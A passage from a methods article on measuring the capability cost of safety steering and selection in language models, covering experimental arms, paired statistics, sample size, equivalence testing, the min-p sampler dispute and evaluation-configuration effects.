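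Each of the same four cells should include a safety score. Suppose that, with the selector, 4% of responses are harmful at the reference temperature and 3% at the higher one. Raising the temperature then lowers the rate of harmful responses by 1 percentage point and capability by 9 points. Few developers would accept that trade, but they would not see it if they only compared the finished system with the original.

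### Further arms

Five more arms answer questions that the four cells leave open.

| Arm | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Random pick at reference settings | The effect of sampling instead of taking the top token |
| Oracle selection | Steered selection from the same pool | Correct answers that the selector passed over |
| Steered selection at several values of N | Random pick from the same pool | The effect of stronger selection |
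| Selector with shuffled scores | Random pick from the same pool | The effect of thresholds and fallback rules |
| Reference model with equal compute | The steered system | What the extra compute could have achieved without steering |

The greedy arm matters because many published scores use greedy decoding. If the model in the example scores 82 with greedy decoding, comparing 82 with 70 suggests a loss of 12 points, but 2 of those points come from switching to ordinary sampling.

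An oracle that selects only for correctness can overstate what a safety selector should achieve, since a correct answer may also be unsafe. A second oracle, restricted to safe candidates, corrects for this. The gap between the two oracles measures the conflict between capability and safety in the candidate pool, and the gap between the restricted oracle and the real selector measures selector error. On tests with few possible answers, a null calibration can show how much of the oracle's score is due to chance.

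Sweeping the pool size N also checks the experiment for errors. At fixed settings, the single-draw score does not depend on N, so if it changes by more than noise, either the software has changed the settings along with the pool size or the grading is faulty.

The experimenter shuffles the scores by randomly reassigning them among the candidates for the same prompt, changing nothing else. This is equivalent to a random pick under plain best-of-N, but it may not be under a filter, which can reject every candidate. Suppose this happens on 3% of prompts, and the filter then returns nothing, which counts as a failure. If those prompts are no harder than the rest, the shuffled version scores about 74 × 0.97 = 71.8 at the steering settings. Of the selector's 4-point cost, 2.2 points then come from leaving prompts unanswered and 1.8 from choosing worse answers. A developer could recover most of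 the 2.2 points by returning a random candidate when all of them fail, if this is safe.

In token-level steering, the experimenter can shuffle the predicted values among the candidate tokens at each step. This disturbs the model about as strongly as real steering but removes the information in the values.

Unlike the other arms, the equal-compute arm measures how much performance users forgo by using the compute for steering. Suppose steering lowers the original system's score from 80 to 70 and samples 16 candidates per prompt. If the unsteered model scores 84 by voting over 16 samples, users get 14 points less than the same compute could have provided. The comparison should also count the selector's compute. This gap should be reported alongside the alignment tax but not included in it, because most developers would not have drawn 16 samples without steering.

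### One pool for each setting

Most arms of the experiment can reuse the same generated answers. With 500 prompts, two settings and 16 candidates per prompt in each setting, the model generates 16,000 answers. The experimenter grades and stores all of them, then runs every selector on the stored copies. The average grade in each pool is the random-pick score, subsets of the pool give the results for smaller values of N, and a vote over the reference pool provides most of the equal-compute arm. Only greedy decoding requires new answers, one per prompt.

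Methods that select during generation take more compute to test. With token-level steering, chunk search or a monitor that deletes text and retries, each experimental arm produces different text, so each needs its own run on the same prompts.

### Pairing by prompt

Some prompts are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a small effect. Pairing removes much of it by comparing two arms on each prompt before averaging. If dᵢ is the difference on prompt i and d̄ is the average over n prompts, the standard error is

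√[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models and extends the approach to several. For the interaction, dᵢ is the capability loss caused by the selector on prompt i at the steering settings minus the loss it causes at the reference settings.

The scores of 74 and 70 in the bottom row of the example come from 500 prompts, with one returned answer per prompt in each arm. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.8 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. If the selector turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 6% of prompts and did the reverse on 2%, the paired standard error is 1.25 points, and the same difference is more than three standard errors from zero.

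In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extend pairing to individual tokens. Top-k, top-p and min-p each keep only the most likely tokens, so for any two of these rules, the set kept by one contains the set kept by the other at each step. Their method draws a token under the wider rule. If the narrower rule allows that token, both arms use it. Otherwise the narrower arm draws again, and the two texts continue separately from there. If the texts never separate on a prompt, that prompt contributes a difference of exactly zero.

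In a test on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, the min-p and top-p texts diverged within 1,024 tokens on 93.5% of prompts. The method still reduced the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with pairing by prompt alone. It could help compare top-k 10 with top-k 40, the mismatch in the token-steering experiment. The tested version requires the same temperature in both arms, so it would not help with the temperature comparison in the two-by-two design.

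### Confidence intervals and sample size

Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent understates the standard error. In an extreme case, a model answers each of 500 prompts 16 times, always succeeding on 74% of the prompts and always failing on the rest. Counting the 8,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 points, but the correct figure is 2.0. The tutorial paper for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, gives the same warning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

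The remedy is to resample whole prompts, because results from the same prompt are not independent. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats and keeping all of each prompt's candidates from every arm. It recalculates the four scores, the interaction and the Shapley shares, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise resamples whole questions, because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

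That work also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An experimenter can do this with the reference pool by randomly splitting each prompt's candidates into two halves and testing for a difference between them. Over many splits, about 5% should show a significant difference at the 5% level. If far more do, the intervals are too narrow.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, a paired experiment needs about

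n = 7.85 × Var(d) / δ²

prompts, where a pilot run supplies the variance of the per-prompt differences. The next table applies the formula to the example, assuming one returned answer per arm and no correlation between the selector's effects at the two settings.

| Effect | Size, points | Variance of d | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector at steering settings | 4 | 0.078 | 385 |
| Selector at reference settings | 1 | 0.050 | 3,920 |
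| Interaction | 3 | 0.128 | 1,120 |

Detecting the interaction takes about three times as many prompts as detecting the larger selector effect, because the interaction is smaller and combines the noise of two differences. A test with 500 prompts could show that the selector does damage at the steering settings but would often miss the interaction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the sample size before the experiment and gives a formula that accounts for repeated answers.

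More samples per prompt help only up to a point. If σ_b² is the variance of the true difference between prompts and σ_w² is the sampling variance within a prompt, then k samples for each of n prompts give a variance of

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n

Raising k reduces only the second term. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that resolving a one-point difference between two common truncation rules takes 8 to 32 samples per prompt on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and would take about 210 on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. If σ_b² is at the upper end of their confidence interval, no number of samples per prompt is enough on AIME.

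### Showing that a tax is small

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large, so failing to find a tax does not show that there isn't one. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would accept, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. At the 5% level, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

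In the example, the selector lowers the capability score by 1 point at the reference settings. With 500 prompts, the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.6. The experiment therefore supports equivalence within 3 points but not within 2, and it would be wrong to report that the selector causes no loss.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used a 3-point equivalence margin to test a method of speeding up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one verifies them. Each prompt went through the large model with and without the small one. In one set of comparisons, safety outcomes changed on 2 to 4 of 953 prompts, and 25 of 27 equivalence tests passed. The other two showed a difference of exactly zero but did not pass because every answer in a capability test had the same grade, which broke the formula for the interval.

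Kadadekar also gives a minimum detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points. That seems far too large for a paired comparison in which at most 4 outcomes in 953 changed, so the calculation probably ignores the pairing. All the tests used greedy decoding, so they provide no evidence about sampling at higher temperatures.

### Equal tuning and the min-p dispute

A comparison can favour the method that received more tuning, even if it uses identical prompts and sound statistics. The dispute over min-p, a truncation rule, is a well-documented example.

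*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping each token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In one example, the model completes a sentence about how a rainbow forms from the dispersion of light. At temperature 3, the probability of "light" is 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. When the model is less certain, the threshold falls and more tokens remain.

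They reported that min-p achieved "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". The table shows part of their evidence, the accuracy of Mistral 7B in percent.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09 | 35.18 | 29.02 | 29.18 |
| 1.0 | 27.67 | 30.86 | 25.00 | 25.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 18.42 | 24.78 | 28.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 6.21 | 6.47 | 26.34 |
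| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 24.55 |

At a fixed temperature of 1.5, min-p leads top-p by nearly 18 points on GSM8K. When each method uses its best temperature, top-p scores 36.09 and min-p scores 35.18, a difference within the margin of error. The GPQA results are weaker than they look, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. At temperature 3, min-p kept the answers readable enough to grade, but they were no better than guesses.

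Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, repeated the GSM8K comparison with equal tuning for each sampler. They tested nine models, each before and after post-training, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 with three random seeds. They also tested six truncation values each for top-k, top-p and min-p, while basic sampling varied only in temperature. The experiments took about 6,000 A100-hours. To equalize tuning, they drew N settings at random for each sampler, with N ranging from 1 to 100, recorded the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions.

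Min-p was then largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Min-p's developers objected that the prompts had the wrong format for most models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher for two Gemma models.

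Each method should be tested with the same number of settings because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the error grows with the number of settings. Suppose every setting has the same true accuracy and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 2 settings will exceed the true accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and the best of 20 by 1.9. The original comparison judged by a language model tested about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for basic sampling.

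Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They withdrew a claim about how many software projects used min-p, added previously omitted human ratings of basic sampling, and ran a new human study. They still defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly pick a temperature, and they cite independent replications at medium and high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures but point out that every sampler performs worse there. Schaeffer writes in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026) that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique.

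The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on the highest accuracy a single answer can reach on GSM8K. It doesn't settle which sampler is better for steering, where a developer may want a higher temperature because the selector benefits from variety. Nguyen and colleagues compared min-p and top-p under majority voting, with 20 settings each. Min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and diversity, but only for one model on one test. The GSM8K sweep graded single answers, so it doesn't test that result.

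An experiment on steering should therefore tune the whole system, including the selector, and give the reference system the same number of tuning trials. Developers often try many combinations of temperature, N and threshold for the steered system but leave the reference system at its defaults. In the example with 1 point of noise, the best of 20 steered settings would look 1.9 points better than it is, which could hide a tax of that size. Choosing the settings on one group of prompts and reporting scores on another removes this bias, though the reference system still needs comparable tuning.

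Testing many hypotheses creates a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the original human ratings, and min-p came out ahead in 5 at the 5% level, but in only 1 after they corrected for the number of tests. An attribution experiment with several arms, models and benchmarks also needs a correction that covers every comparison, including those left out of the final table.

### A capability test that exercises the pipeline

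Some capability tests cannot detect the damage that steering does. In a common form of multiple-choice test, the model reads a question once, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The model writes no answer, so the selector has no candidates to choose from, and raising the temperature doesn't change which letter is most probable. The measured tax is therefore exactly zero, even if the system can no longer write a correct solution.

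Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, encountered this problem with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. They applied the vector only at the last token position. This affects every new token in a long answer, but it intervenes only once when the model is tested in a single pass on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they applied the vector at all positions.

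This drop shows that MMLU can detect damage when steering affects enough of the computation, so the flat result was no evidence that last-position steering was harmless. Bhandari and Wade switched to GSM8K, which required the model to write out its reasoning in up to 512 tokens. They used greedy decoding, which suited their method. A system that samples and selects needs a test in which the model samples full answers at the steering settings and the selector picks among them.

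A positive control takes little effort and checks whether the test can detect a loss of capability. Before trusting a small measured tax, the experimenter runs the test on a system that is certain to be worse, such as one that samples at temperature 2 without truncation. If the score doesn't fall, the test is unsuitable.

Bhandari and Wade also measure each method's capability loss at the strength where steering reaches a set fraction of its maximum effect on behaviour, rather than at the same nominal strength for every method. This prevents a method from appearing to cause little capability loss only because it barely steers. For safety steering, the equivalent is to compare capability at equal rates of harmful responses.

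Experiments that attribute an alignment tax correctly measure each loss from the model's own unsteered score. Compressing Mistral-7B's weights to 4 bits lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so comparing the steered, compressed model with the original would have counted those 18 points as a loss from steering. The difference in capability loss from steering sentiment between 4-bit and full-precision models was −1.7 points, with a 90% interval from −6.7 to 3.3. This result is inconclusive because the interval allows for a sizeable effect.

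### How evaluation settings change alignment scores

The safety side of the comparison needs the same care. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran five alignment tests on three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under many plausible configurations, varying the prompt template, decoding method, number of worked examples in the prompt and scoring method.

These configuration choices could produce all six possible rankings of the three models on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. A narrower set of standard configurations still produced five. On three of the four tests with written answers, the configuration explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model. All three models had 4-bit weights, and three are too few to tell how often rankings change in general.

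Li, Fan and Zhuang also ran one model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages measured somewhat different things. For example, one compared the probabilities of complete answers, while another compared the probabilities of the option letters.

Differences of this size exceed most of the safety gains and capability losses that steering studies report, so a published score is a poor substitute for running the reference system in the same software as the steered one. Even with matched arms, the attribution might hold only for one prompt template. Repeating the four cells with a second template would show whether temperature still accounts for most of the loss.

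### Reporting checklist

A report on the alignment tax of a system that samples and selects should give:

- capability and safety scores for all four cells, with the interaction
- the temperature, truncation rule, order of the two, prompt, maximum length and N in every arm
- the full selection rule, including how it breaks ties and what it returns when it rejects every candidate
- results for greedy decoding, oracle selection, shuffled scores, equal compute and several values of N
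- the number of settings tried for each arm, and whether the prompts used for tuning also appear in the results
- the number of prompts, confidence intervals from resampling them, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect
- how the software graded the answers, and how many were unreadable or cut off
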